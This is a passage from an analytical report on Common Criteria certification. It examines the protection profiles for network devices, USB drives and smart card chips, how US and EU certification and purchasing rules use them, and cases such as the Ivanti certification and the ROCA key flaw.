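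By the time the USB profile appeared on the portal in November 2020, the project had lost momentum. A status sheet from Common Criteria (2021), dated 3 May, lists nine national schemes as involved but has a dash in place of endorsement statements. The post of project manager was vacant. The iTC had responded to American and German comments on how to evaluate the cryptography and was waiting for a reply, with an updated version due that month. The sheet records no product that had used the profile. The portal still lists the USB iTC among its eight endorsed communities, and the iTC's own page still gives a December 2018 deadline for comments.

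This outcome had several causes. The cryptographic work was slow, the drive encryption profiles had a head start of more than five years, and at least one interested government kept separate requirements. But the governments and vendors had agreed on a list of threats within about a year of the ESR, apparently without much trouble. They then took six more years to publish a profile with a way to test products against it, and by May 2021 no nation had committed to buying products that met it. Meanwhile, the network device community had found buyers, and by December 2023 it was correcting version 3.0 of its profile.

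## Network devices: what the shared profile covers and excludes

Routers, switches and firewalls have had a collaborative profile since February 2015, and it has fared much better than the one for USB sticks. The current edition is version 4.0 of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), dated 25 November, from ND iTC, the international technical community for these products. On its website, ND iTC describes its members as certification bodies, laboratories and vendors, and does not mention companies that buy routers.

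The profile sets baseline requirements for any device with an infrastructure role in a network. The two main requirements are that administrators can manage the device securely from a remote location and that software updates come from a trusted source. The device may be physical, in which case the evaluation covers the whole device. It may be virtual, running as software with its own operating system inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware). It may also be distributed, with several components that meet the requirements only when they work together.

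### Eight threats

| What an attacker does | What the device must do |
|---|---|
| Poses as an administrator, or intercepts or replays an administrator's session | Require a login, encrypt remote sessions and end idle ones |
| Breaks weak encryption or works out a badly made key | Use approved algorithms and sound random numbers |
| Exploits a badly designed or non-standard protocol | Use IPsec, TLS, DTLS, HTTPS or SSH |
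| Exploits a weak check of who is at the other end, such as a guessable shared password | Identify the other end reliably |
| Supplies a compromised software update | Authenticate the update before installing it |
| Changes the security settings without the administrator noticing | Record events and send the records to another machine |
| Steals or replaces keys and passwords, or guesses a weak password | Keep keys unreadable and store passwords securely |
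| Takes advantage of a security function that has failed | Test its own software and encryption |

All eight threats are to the device itself and to traffic that starts or ends there, such as an administrator's session. Common Criteria documents usually link each threat to an objective, and the objective to the requirements that counter the threat. Version 4.0 omits the objectives and lists the requirements directly under each threat, so a reader can quickly see what a laboratory will check. The profile also includes one organisational policy, which requires the device to show administrators a warning notice before they log in.

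### Twelve assumptions

The profile also makes twelve assumptions. In the areas they cover, it expects no assurance from the device, and "requirements are not included to mitigate the threats associated". Seven of the assumptions apply to every device:

- Somebody protects the device against physical attack.
- Administrators use it only for networking and install no unrelated software.
- The device does not protect traffic that passes through it on the way to somewhere else.
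- Administrators are trained, follow the guidance, choose strong passwords and mean no harm.
- An administrator regularly installs the updates that the vendor releases for known vulnerabilities.
- The computer that holds an administrator's private keys protects them.
- Administrators make sure that nobody can recover keys or passwords from discarded equipment.

One more assumption, which applies only to distributed devices, is that somebody checks that every component is running and recording events. The other four apply only to virtual devices and concern the virtualisation system, the software that runs the virtual machines. They are that its administrators are trustworthy and update it, that it keeps the virtual machines apart, and that somebody has configured it correctly.

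### A compromised update, from threat to test

An attacker who can replace a router's software can disable every other protection the profile requires. This threat is listed in the profile as T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE, and the main requirement that addresses it is FPT_TUD_EXT.1. Administrators must be able to see which version is running and start an update manually. The device itself must authenticate each update with a digital signature or a certificate before installing it, rather than leaving the check to the administrator.

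The supporting document for evaluation laboratories prescribes two tests of device updates (ND iTC, 2025). In the first, the evaluator installs a genuine update and confirms that the version number changes correctly. In the second, the evaluator tries to install three invalid updates: a genuine update with some of its bytes altered, an update with no signature, and an update with a well-formed signature from an unknown key. The device must reject all three and still report the same version. The evaluator repeats both tests for every way in which the device accepts updates, and for every component of a distributed device. A device that fails a prescribed test fails the evaluation.

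The profile works here because the threat is clear, the requirement addresses it, and two laboratories would be unlikely to reach different verdicts, but two related attacks would still succeed.

One attack uses an old update with a known weakness. The USB profile at least counted this as a threat, but a note to the requirement in the network device profile lets owners return to an older version because they sometimes need to undo a faulty update.

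In the other attack, someone breaks into the vendor's systems and gets malicious code signed. Any ordinary reading of the threat would count the result as a compromised update, yet a router that had passed both tests would still install it. The mandatory requirements on the vendor's own processes cover labelling the product and tracking its versions, so a laboratory need not ask how the vendor protects its signing key.

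### Three exclusions

The profile does not require a device to resist tampering or other attacks by someone with physical access. It relies on the same locked-room assumption that Alder, the hypothetical router maker, wrote into its security target. The profile does require secure remote management, so Birch, which assumed that nobody would manage its router remotely, would have to drop that assumption and fix its login page.

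Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for equipment in a data centre, where the owner controls who enters the room and a lock costs less than a tamper-resistant case for every machine. The same reasoning doesn't hold for the pharmacies, because their routers sit under shop counters. If a device has a console port for administrators, the laboratory tests management through that port, but not whether an intruder could bypass the login by opening the case.

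No other profile fills the gap in physical protection. A vendor can combine the network device profile with certain add-on modules that add threats and requirements for a particular kind of product. The list that ND iTC (2026) published on 30 March 2026 includes no module for physical protection. Two of the listed modules are for internet telephones and wireless access points, which often sit in lobbies and corridors. The exclusion looks convenient for products like these, since vendors know where customers will put them.

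The profile excludes the threat of a **malicious administrator**. The core of this exclusion is reasonable, because someone has to be able to change a router's settings, and the router cannot check whether a permitted change serves the owner. The profile does address the threat indirectly, by requiring the device to record what each administrator does and to be able to send the records to another machine, where a colleague can read them. A dishonest administrator can still do damage but is more likely to get caught.

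The assumption also makes administrators responsible for setting strong passwords and following the guidance, which many may fail to do because they are busy rather than malicious. Version 4.0 gave them another duty. In version 3.0, Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023), the assumption about limited functionality was that the device did not offer a platform for general-purpose software. Version 4.0 instead assumes that administrators will not install such software, even if the device has an interface that would let them. The new wording is a more legitimate assumption, because the standard does not let vendors assume things about the product's own behaviour. But it also allows a device that makes installing such software easy. The matching objective in version 4.0 still describes a device with no general-purpose computing capabilities, which does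 not quite agree with the new assumption.

The shared profile does not protect the traffic that passes through a network device. It has to suit routers, switches, firewalls and intrusion detectors, which do different things with traffic, so it leaves that protection to other profiles and modules.

A module therefore covers this exclusion, provided that the right one exists and the vendor uses it. For version 3.0e, the list has eleven modules, including ones for firewalls, intrusion prevention and virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which encrypt traffic between sites. The American national scheme owns ten of them. For version 4.0, the list had only two by the end of March 2026, one for firewalls and one for optical networks. Vendors that wanted a VPN gateway evaluated still had to use version 3.0e, which remains current.

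The pharmacies' three threats come out like this:

| Threat | Under version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| An outsider reads traffic between branches | Not covered without a VPN module |
| An attacker logs in as administrator over the network | Laboratory tests it |
| An intruder opens the case or plugs into the console port | Assumption: physical protection, though the laboratory tests any console login |

Alder's and Birch's own security targets both covered encrypted traffic between branches more fully than the shared baseline does, but the baseline covers remote login more fully than Birch's target did.

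### Exact conformance

As with USB devices, a vendor must include all of the profile's mandatory requirements, which cover both what the device does and how the laboratory evaluates it. The vendor may add optional requirements from Annex A and must add any requirements from Annex B that its choices trigger. If it picks IPsec for remote administration, it must also include the detailed requirements for IPsec. It may use a requirement more than once, for example to describe two separate encrypted channels.

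A vendor may add no other security requirements, whether taken from the standard's catalogue or written by the vendor. The profile also fixes the threats and assumptions. The vendor omits the passages marked for virtual or distributed devices if its product is neither, and adopts the rest.

Version 1.0 of the profile had to define this rule itself, as a narrower form of an older rule called strict conformance. Version 4.0 can refer to a definition in the standard. Annex K.3 of the recognition arrangement supports the rule by limiting the certificate to what the profile defines. Under the arrangement, other nations also recognise evaluations only up to a set level of thoroughness.

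A vendor therefore cannot certify more than the profile's minimum, except through approved modules. Birch gets no credit for its sturdy case, just as a USB vendor gets none for a tamper-evident one, and its certificate will look the same as that of a competitor with a flimsy case. The technical community decides which modules to allow, but says that listing a module does not mean endorsing it.

The rule is still well justified. It makes products easier to compare, lets a laboratory reuse its test plan, and keeps a vendor from padding its security target with easy extras that make a weak product look thorough. It also stops a vendor from dropping a threat that its product handles badly, as Birch did with remote login. For buyers whose needs match the baseline, a certificate issued under it is a clear improvement on the one for Windows 2000.

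### What a vendor can still choose

The vendor still has some say over what counts as part of the product. The vendor of a virtual router, for example, decides whether the evaluation covers only the virtual machine or also the virtualisation system and the hardware underneath. If it includes them, the virtualisation system must meet the relevant requirements, and the laboratory must test each combination the vendor claims unless the vendor can show that the combinations are equivalent.

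The evaluation excludes a vendor's central management console if the routers meet all the requirements without it. But a customer may run hundreds of routers from that console, and anyone who breaks into it may be able to change all of them.

The vendor also partly chooses the configuration. The supporting document accepts that a device will probably have security functions outside the scope, and requires the manual to make clear which functions the laboratory examined. If several models differ only in ways that do not affect the required functions, the laboratory can test one for the whole family.

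Many requirements also let the vendor choose from listed options. The vendor decides which protocols protect remote administration, whether the device installs updates automatically, and how it reacts when a self-test fails. Evaluators test only what the vendor has selected. A vendor with poor automatic updates can leave them out of its claims, and the certificate will then provide no evidence about them.

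Theequirements on how a vendor handles and fixes reported flaws in its products are optional, which is surprising because the profile assumes that administrators regularly install fixes for known vulnerabilities. The vendor decides whether the laboratory checks that it has a procedure for producing those fixes, so an administrator who follows the guidance can still wait months for a patch.

Vendors can choose the version as well. Versions 3.0e and 4.0 are both current, while the community has retired version 2.2e.

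### How the scope changed from 2015 to 2025

Version 2.0 of the Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2017) added distributed devices to its scope. By version 2.2e (2020), the profile also covered virtual devices.

| Version | Date | Threats and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27 February 2015 | Nine threats and six assumptions; virtual and distributed devices out of scope |
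| 2.0 | 5 May 2017 | Eight assumptions, with new ones on distributed devices and discarded equipment |
| 2.2e | 23 March 2020 | The nine threats of 2015; twelve assumptions, with four on virtual devices |
| 3.0 | 6 April 2023 | Eight threats, because password guessing became part of the threat to credentials; twelve assumptions |
| 4.0 | 25 November 2025 | The same eight threats and twelve assumptions, with some changes of wording |

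The number of assumptions doubled, but five of the six new ones apply only to distributed or virtual devices, which the first version did not cover. The increase therefore mostly does not shift existing responsibilities away from vendors. For an ordinary physical router, the only new assumption concerns discarded equipment. Some of the rewording helps buyers. Version 3.0 required the virtualisation system to provide "sufficient isolation" between virtual machines, while version 4.0 specifies that it must control access to physical, virtual and network resources, which a buyer can check.

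The threats are harder to judge. The community added none in almost eleven years. It may have written the list so broadly that new techniques, such as a new way to gain administrator access, fit under the old headings. The requirements under those headings did change, especially those on cryptography, and the supporting document's glossary now includes algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. But nobody reopened the exclusions. Physical attack, malicious administrators and traffic passing through the device are still outside the scope, as they were in 2015.

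Major versions took just over two years, almost six years and just over two and a half years to arrive. Because that is far too slow to keep up with new weaknesses, laboratories must search current databases as well as look for weaknesses known when the profile came out. These databases include the American government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. Every laboratory must also consider a list of suspected flaws, which is meant to pass on what the community has learned. The supporting document places this list in Annex A.5, but its Annex A ends at A.4.

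### How hard the laboratory looks

Besides running the prescribed tests, the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities at the lowest of the standard's five grades. This search covers the entire device, including functions about which the vendor has made no claims. The evaluator looks up the product and its components in vulnerability databases, infers possible flaws from the manuals and the device's behaviour, and scans for open network ports. Fuzz testing, which sends a device malformed data to see whether it misbehaves, is "recommended but not mandated".

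The vendor must fix any flaw that an attacker with basic attack potential could exploit. If the vendor, the laboratory and the certification body agree that a flaw needs a stronger attacker, and nothing else makes it urgent, the vendor may leave it in place. The laboratory records the flaw in a confidential report for the certification body. The public report omits it and states only that no remaining vulnerability is exploitable at the basic level. A government agency worried about foreign intelligence services would want the confidential report, because it lists the flaws that stronger attackers could exploit.

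### Three attacks

Palo Alto Networks, Juniper and Cisco have all had products certified against earlier versions of the profile, and attackers exploited devices from all three in 2024 and 2025. A certificate covers one software version in one configuration, and many of the victims were probably running a different version or configuration. The attacks are therefore better evidence about the profile's threats and tests than about any particular certificate.

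In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewalls that attackers were already using. Anyone who could reach the web page for managing the firewall could become an administrator without logging in. This is within the threat scope, under the first of the eight threats, and a firewall with the flaw violates a mandatory requirement. However, the flaw was effectively untested, because an evaluator has to try each supported way of managing the device but would have found it only by guessing that a specially crafted web request could skip the login, or perhaps by fuzzing. The company had advised customers to let only trusted internal addresses reach the page, so some of the blame could be passed to administrators who had ignored the guidance. The flaw still violates the requirement, which is meant to stop people who reach the login page from getting past it.

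The Juniper case, which the security company Mandiant described in March 2025, is mostly outside the profile's scope. A Chinese-linked espionage group used legitimate credentials to get into routers that were past the end of their supported life, and installed backdoors on them. The profile lists stolen credentials as a threat, but its requirements protect only those stored on the device. It assumes that credentials kept elsewhere, such as on an administrator's computer, are secure. It also assumes that administrators install updates, which they cannot do once the vendor stops making them. The group also inserted code into a program that was already running, to get around the router's check for unauthorised software. The profile's mandatory software check runs when the device starts up, so it would not have caught this.

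In September 2025, Cisco disclosed that attackers had combined two previously unknown flaws in its ASA firewalls' VPN web service. On some older models, they also altered the code that starts the device, with changes that survived restarts and software updates.

The break-in fell within the profile's scope, but the evaluation did not test for it. Although the VPN function belongs in a separate module, the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities covers the whole device, including that web service. A database search could not have found unreported flaws, and fuzzing was optional.

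The altered start-up code was also in scope, but the required test is weak. The device must check its firmware when it starts, but the check may be unreliable if an attacker has changed the code that runs first. Newer Cisco models begin the check in hardware that is harder for an attacker to rewrite. The self-test requirement in version 4.0 does not specify where the check must begin. That version appeared two months after the disclosure, so its text must have been nearly finished when the disclosure was made.

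## How the United States and Europe use the shared profiles

The network device profile binds only the vendors that claim it. A router maker can still write its own security target, as Alder and Birch did. Whether a vendor accepts the shared list depends on what it gains, and that depends mostly on the governments that recognise certificates, buy equipment and make laws.

### The 2014 recognition arrangement

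Under Article 2 of the 2014 arrangement, other nations recognise evaluation work up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative profile. If it does not, the vendor may choose its own threats, but other nations recognise the work only up to EAL2. A product certified at EAL5 without a collaborative profile remains EAL5 at home, but other nations should treat it as EAL2 under the rules on CCRA's *Certified Products*, the arrangement's public list.

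Annex K.1 narrows the first route by limiting collaborative profiles to work up to EAL2, unless the iTC shows that different national schemes can reproduce the higher-level work. An attempt to break into a chip depends much more on the expert who carries it out than a prescribed test of updates does, so a foreign government has less reason to rely on the result.

Recognition gives a router maker little incentive to use the network device profile. The profile requires only the lowest grade of vulnerability search, and an evaluation at that grade is recognised even if the vendor chooses its own threats.

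The EAL2 limit was contentious before the arrangement existed. In September 2012 every nation on the management committee supported collaborative profiles, but two objected to capping recognition at EAL2 for all other products. The published Common Criteria record does not name the two or give their reasons. The cap fits the committee's aim of comparable results, because nations would no longer have to accept each other's work where it depended most on judgement and had no agreed method.

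The cap most disadvantages countries whose laboratories specialise in thorough evaluations. In 2024, France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 171 of the 186 certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *CC Statistics 2024*, an annual count by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec. Such countries had reason to object to the cap, but figures from 2024 can't show which ones did so in 2012.

### American purchasing

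Government purchasing in the United States gives vendors an incentive to follow the shared profiles, but recognition does not. Under Policy No. 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems, agencies buying commercial security products for systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information must choose from a list kept by the national scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). NIAP accepts only products evaluated against profiles it has approved, and it requires exact conformance. A vendor that drops one of a profile's threats therefore cannot sell the product to agencies for these systems.

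A collaborative profile may still need a national scheme's endorsement. In a position statement on security components built into larger devices, NIAP agreed with the ESR but promised to list conforming products only if NIAP endorsed the finished profile. New Zealand's security manual, from its signals intelligence agency GCSB, describes a similar preference for approved profiles in the scheme New Zealand uses with Australia. That scheme caps traditional evaluations at EAL2 to move vendors towards those profiles.

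A buyer with this much influence can also ask for more than the shared profile does. According to the testing company atsec, NIAP keeps a table of acceptable cryptography that overrides every profile. Under the newest edition of the standard, a vendor may not select an algorithm that is missing from the table, even if a collaborative profile permits it. The NSA also runs Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a programme that protects classified information with layers of commercial products. Its *CSfC Components List* points vendors to the selections the NSA requires for each type of product, including some that are optional in the profile. These additions make sense for classified networks, but they bring back some of the national differences that shared profiles were meant to remove.

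NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) describes the testing as recognised but not required in the private sector. The pharmacy chain can still benefit from the tests by buying a router whose maker had it certified for the federal market. But the government's needs shaped the list of threats, and government routers are more likely than the chain's to be in locked rooms.

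### A VPN certified as a network device

Until 2025, the American rules required an approved profile but did not ensure that it suited the product. The problem came to light through Ivanti Connect Secure, which employees use to reach their organisation's network through an encrypted tunnel. Ivanti marketed it as a VPN but had it evaluated only against the network device profile, which leaves VPN functions to a separate module. The product was therefore certified without any test of its main function, according to the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025).

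This was unusual, because vendors of more than 97% of the VPNs on NIAP's list had used a VPN profile as well as at least one other. The auditors do not explain Ivanti's choice, so it is unclear whether Ivanti left out the VPN profile for convenience. NIAP held that agencies should use only the certified features and read the documents to find out which those were. Its list didn't clearly state whether a laboratory had tested all of a product's features.

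The laboratory made its original search of public records in October 2023. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two previously unknown flaws that let attackers get past the login and steal credentials. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA both issued emergency directives that month. NIAP still certified the product on 23 February, relying on the laboratory's report that Ivanti had patched the flaws. NIAP did not know that Ivanti had since disclosed another flaw and issued replacement patches. The auditors do not claim that VPN tests would have found any of these flaws.

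In February 2025, after the auditors raised the matter, NIAP changed its rule to require that the chosen profile cover the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* interprets this as applying to modules too, so a vendor whose product connects wirelessly may have to explain why it left out the module for wireless clients. The rule no longer allows Ivanti's choice of profile, but it doesn't address threats that no profile covers.

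NIAP also agreed to show on its list, by February 2026, which features had been tested and which had not. It was slower to act on the certificates themselves. The auditors had told it about the additional flaws in May 2024, but the product was still on the list at the end of July 2025. NIAP then removed the version it had certified in 2024 but left a newer one that it had certified in June 2025. An out-of-date entry can matter as much as a gap in the profile to agencies that buy from the list.

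### The European scheme

The EU adopted its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on 31 January 2024. It uses the Common Criteria but gives vendors more freedom to choose which threats to address. Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* lets an applicant define its own security target or claim conformance to a certified profile. Article 7 limits this freedom by requiring evaluations to follow any applicable profile in Annex II.

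The scheme has two assurance levels, based on the standard's five grades of vulnerability search. "Substantial" covers the first two grades and "high" covers the other three. For the top two grades, the product must normally belong to a field with agreed European evaluation methods, or to a class with a suitable profile in Annex II. Europe requires shared methods or profiles mainly for its most thorough evaluations, whereas the United States requires a common list of threats even for basic ones. A buyer of a product certified as "high" knows that the laboratory searched hard for vulnerabilities, but may still have to check which attackers the vendor chose to consider.

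Some European rules would help with that check. The certificate or its accompanying report must state whether it covers the whole product or only part, and the vendor must promise to advertise the certification only within its scope. A note that the certificate covered only part of the product would have alerted Ivanti's customers.

Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, objected to several parts of the draft in 2023. It wanted the draft to recommend listed profiles rather than require them, calling a requirement "limiting", and complained that the draft did not provide for profiles recognised outside the EU. It also worried about a passage telling member states to leave the international arrangement in the areas the new scheme covered. Eurosmart argued that businesses needed international recognition and that member states should stay until the EU had an equivalent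 agreement.

The two systems now operate side by side. The arrangement's management committee has a coexistence policy dated 19 March 2025, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has written procedures for applying it. Article 2 still limits what other nations must recognise, so a "high" certificate without a collaborative profile gets less recognition outside Europe. The EU has since amended its scheme, most recently on 8 December 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the changes as covering definitions, product series and the maintenance of certificates.

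European schemes can use the collaborative profiles but do not always keep up with new versions. BSI's *Collaborative Protection Profiles* explains how Germany applies the network device profile and requires evaluators to record a separate verdict for each prescribed activity. The page still lists version 2.2e as current, although the technical community has retired it. It also lists 21 official interpretations that evaluators must take into account. The certification body supplies these on request, and anyone who wants to know exactly what a German certificate under that version means would need to ask for them.

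### How many certificates claim a collaborative profile

By jtsec's count, 323 of the 382 products newly certified in 2024 (85%) conformed to a protection profile of some kind. That is far above the 14% that Kaluvuri and colleagues found for around 2012, even allowing for their figure being an average across categories.

Most of these profiles are not collaborative. The most popular, with 80 products, was for smart card chips, and the industry uses it mainly in Europe. The network device profile, which is collaborative, came second with 57 products, or 15% of all products certified that year. jtsec gives no total for collaborative profiles, but their share was at least 15%. The drive encryption profiles, which made up 11% of profile use in the United States and Canada, would raise that share.

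The five busiest schemes used the standard in very different ways in 2024:

| National scheme | Products certified | At EAL4 or above | Against a profile, with no assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 74 | 72 | 0 |
| United States | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| Netherlands | 69 | 62 | 5 |
| Germany | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| Canada | 33 | 0 | 31 |

Many of the European products at EAL4 or above also conformed to a profile, usually for chips, passports or electronic signatures. The network device profile accounted for 42% of profile use in the United States and Canada, but was not among the four that jtsec names for Europe. Part of this difference comes from what each region's laboratories test, since Europe has many chip makers. But American purchasing rules would also produce this pattern if they were the main reason to use the shared list.

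Figures from NIAP's director support this. Rolf (2025), in *US NIAP Overview*, reported 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year, of which 48% were of network devices and 9% of drive encryption, so more than half were in classes with a collaborative profile. Of the 36 network device evaluations that Rolf broke down by module, sixteen used the baseline profile alone and only seven included the module for VPN gateways. Some of the sixteen devices may have had no other important functions, but their certificates provide little evidence about the traffic passing through them.

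### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, applies to most hardware and software on the EU market that connects to a device or network. Its main obligations are due to take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to meet essential security requirements whether or not any customer asks for them. For example, they must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones for a support period of normally at least five years. By contrast, the network device profile makes its requirements on handling reported flaws optional.

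The essential requirements are the same for every product, but the proof that a manufacturer needs depends on the product's class:

| Class | Examples | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most connected products | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Routers, operating systems, VPN products | Its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards or holds a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an independent body's |
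| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems | An independent body's assessment or a suitable EU certificate |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission has asked for general standards and for standards on particular product classes, and the latter will serve some of the same purposes as a protection profile. An EU certificate can create the same presumption, but only for the requirements it covers. In February 2025, ENISA published an annex on using the certification scheme for this purpose.

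This could be a real improvement for the pharmacies. They have no purchasing policy that could influence a router maker, but the maker will have to comply with the act to sell to them in the EU. It must also assess its product's risks based on the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. Alder would find it hard to argue that putting a branch router under a shop counter was unforeseeable. If the router standard assumed a locked room, Alder could not rely on it alone to show that it had dealt with intruders.

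The act also puts more pressure on whoever writes the standard. A router maker that follows the standard in full can assess its own product instead of paying an independent body to do it. Each threat in the standard makes self-assessment more expensive for every maker, so makers have more reason to argue for convenient exclusions than they did when only sales to governments depended on the standard. An authority can still examine a maker's risk assessment even if the product meets the standard, but it would need a reason to pick that product from the many on the market.

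Mistakes may also take longer to correct once a list of threats has legal force. Commenting on the certification scheme, Eurosmart warned that naming technical documents in a regulation's annex would make updating them "exceedingly complex". The network device community has been slow to revise its profile even without having to change any law.

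## Smart card chips and payment terminals

Chip makers, rather than an international technical community, wrote the profile that vendors claimed most often in 2024, which covers the chips in payment cards and passports. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sponsored the current edition, *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025). The first three also developed the previous edition, *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014), with Inside Secure. An earlier version dates from June 2007, five years before the governments agreed on their plan for collaborative profiles.

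Eurosmart, the trade association that criticised the draft European scheme, maintains the profile. Outsiders could comment on the latest draft from 1 to 12 September 2025, according to Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025). That is a short period, but the revision was mainly meant to match the newest edition of the standard. Germany's BSI then certified the revised profile, as Eurosmart announced in March in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

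### Seven threats and no locked room

An industry that writes its own list of threats might be expected to keep it short and easy. The chip makers' list is neither.

| What an attacker does | Example |
|---|---|
| Measures what the chip gives off in normal use | Works out a key from power consumption, radio emissions or timing |
| Probes the inside of the chip | Reads data from its internal wires |
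| Makes the chip malfunction | Uses a flash of light or a power glitch to cause an error |
| Alters the chip | Cuts a connection to disable a security feature |
| Forces a leak | Causes a fault that makes the chip's signals reveal a secret |
| Misuses leftover functions | Reads the memory through a factory test mode |
| Predicts random numbers | Guesses a key that the chip made with too little randomness |

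Anyone can buy or steal a payment card and take it to a workshop, so the chip profile doesn't assume the protection of a locked room like Alder's. It treats every kind of interaction with the chip as possible. Chips must resist attackers with "high attack potential", the top rating, and undergo the most thorough of the standard's five grades of vulnerability search. The network device profile requires only the lowest rating and the lowest grade of search. Chip makers must also have a procedure for handling reported flaws, which is optional for router makers.

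The chip makers probably accepted such a demanding list because their customers would not have agreed to a weaker one. A bank loses money if its cards can be cloned, and it can't rely on guarded buildings to protect cards that people carry with them.

The first assumption is that the companies that package the chip and load personal data onto it protect it until it reaches the user. The second is that the card's software, which usually comes from another company, handles keys and other sensitive data properly. Both leave the threat to someone who can deal with it, and a laboratory can evaluate the software separately on top of the certified chip.

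The second assumption can still fail. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified library that offered both secure functions and faster ones. According to its security target, the fast functions had no protection against power analysis. A certified smart card built on the library leaked its signing keys, probably because the card's developers had used the fast functions by mistake.

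Vendors follow the older rule of strict conformance, which requires them to adopt everything in the profile but lets them add threats and requirements. A chip maker with an unusual protection can therefore have it tested and certified, whereas Birch could not do this for its sturdy case.

### A shared list of attacks

Two laboratories could read the same seven threats and try different attacks, so the industry keeps a common catalogue of attack methods. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes the group behind the catalogue as an informal group of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The group became JHAS, a subgroup on hardware attacks under a European recognition agreement. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) credits the companies in the group and government agencies from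 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

The public part of the catalogue is now a document of the EU's certification scheme. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft of the second version, outlines nine families of attack, from cutting into the chip to exploiting faulty software. Laboratories must consider all of them but don't have to carry out every one, and they are encouraged to look for new ones. The draft refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* gives the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable version.

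Keeping attack techniques in a confidential catalogue, rather than in the public profile, lets the group add new ones without changing the profile, whose threats are broad enough to cover them. It also avoids giving criminals instructions. But an outsider who suspects that the laboratories are missing something can't easily check.

### Scoring an attack

No chip resists every attack, so evaluators estimate how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. They add two scores, one for discovering the attack and one for repeating it from instructions. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, written on behalf of JHAS, gives a worked example in which the attacker opens a chip with no special protection and reads the signals on its internal wires.

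| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Its commands: 2 | None: 0 |
| Number of chips | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | Not needed: 0 | Does not apply |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

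The total is 23. On the current scale, 21 to 24 points means the chip resists attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, the second of four ratings. The profile requires the top rating, which starts at 31, so this chip would fail.

Suppose the maker covers the wires with a protective shield. If the attacker now needs over a month to discover the attack, up to a month to repeat it, and equipment costing more than €200,000 for both phases, the score rises by eight points to 31, and the chip passes. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform, shows the scale still in use in May 2026.

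The scores are less exact than they look. Evaluators estimate many of them, the chip maker can challenge the result, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. Keeping the design secret also raises the score. In an example from Thiebeauld (2015), extracting an encryption key from a secure chip scores 26, and six of those points are for design information that the maker restricts to a small team. If the attacker could do without that information, the score would fall to 20 and the rating would drop two steps, although the chip would be the same.

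### ROCA

In 2017, researchers disclosed that a software library on Infineon's chips generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA user publishes one key and keeps the other secret, and nobody should be able to calculate the secret key from the public one. The library built its keys from prime numbers with a recognisable pattern, which an attacker with enough computing time could use to find the secret key without touching the card. The flaw became known as ROCA.

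Laboratories had evaluated chips that carried this library. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists an Infineon chip certified at EAL5 with the top grade of vulnerability search, and the chip's optional parts include the faulty version of the library. Janovsky and colleagues trace that version to certificates from 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years.

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) matched 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that refer to those 16. A reference does not prove that a product is vulnerable, since some certificates only mention an earlier model. The researchers therefore trained a program to distinguish those mentions from references that show one product relies on another. By their count, 77 other certified products relied, directly or through another product, on a single Infineon chip certified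 with the faulty library.

Finding the affected products was hard even for governments. In June 2017, an Austrian provider sent all EU members a warning that named two vulnerable products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

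ROCA was within the scope of the evaluations. The only cryptographic service the profile requires is random number generation, but Infineon had added the RSA library to what the laboratory evaluated, and the evaluation is meant to prevent key theft. However, the attack families in today's catalogue mostly involve an attacker who has physical possession of the chip, and none concerns patterns in finished keys. If the catalogue was similar then, it may have led the laboratories to focus on other attacks.

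### EUCLEAK

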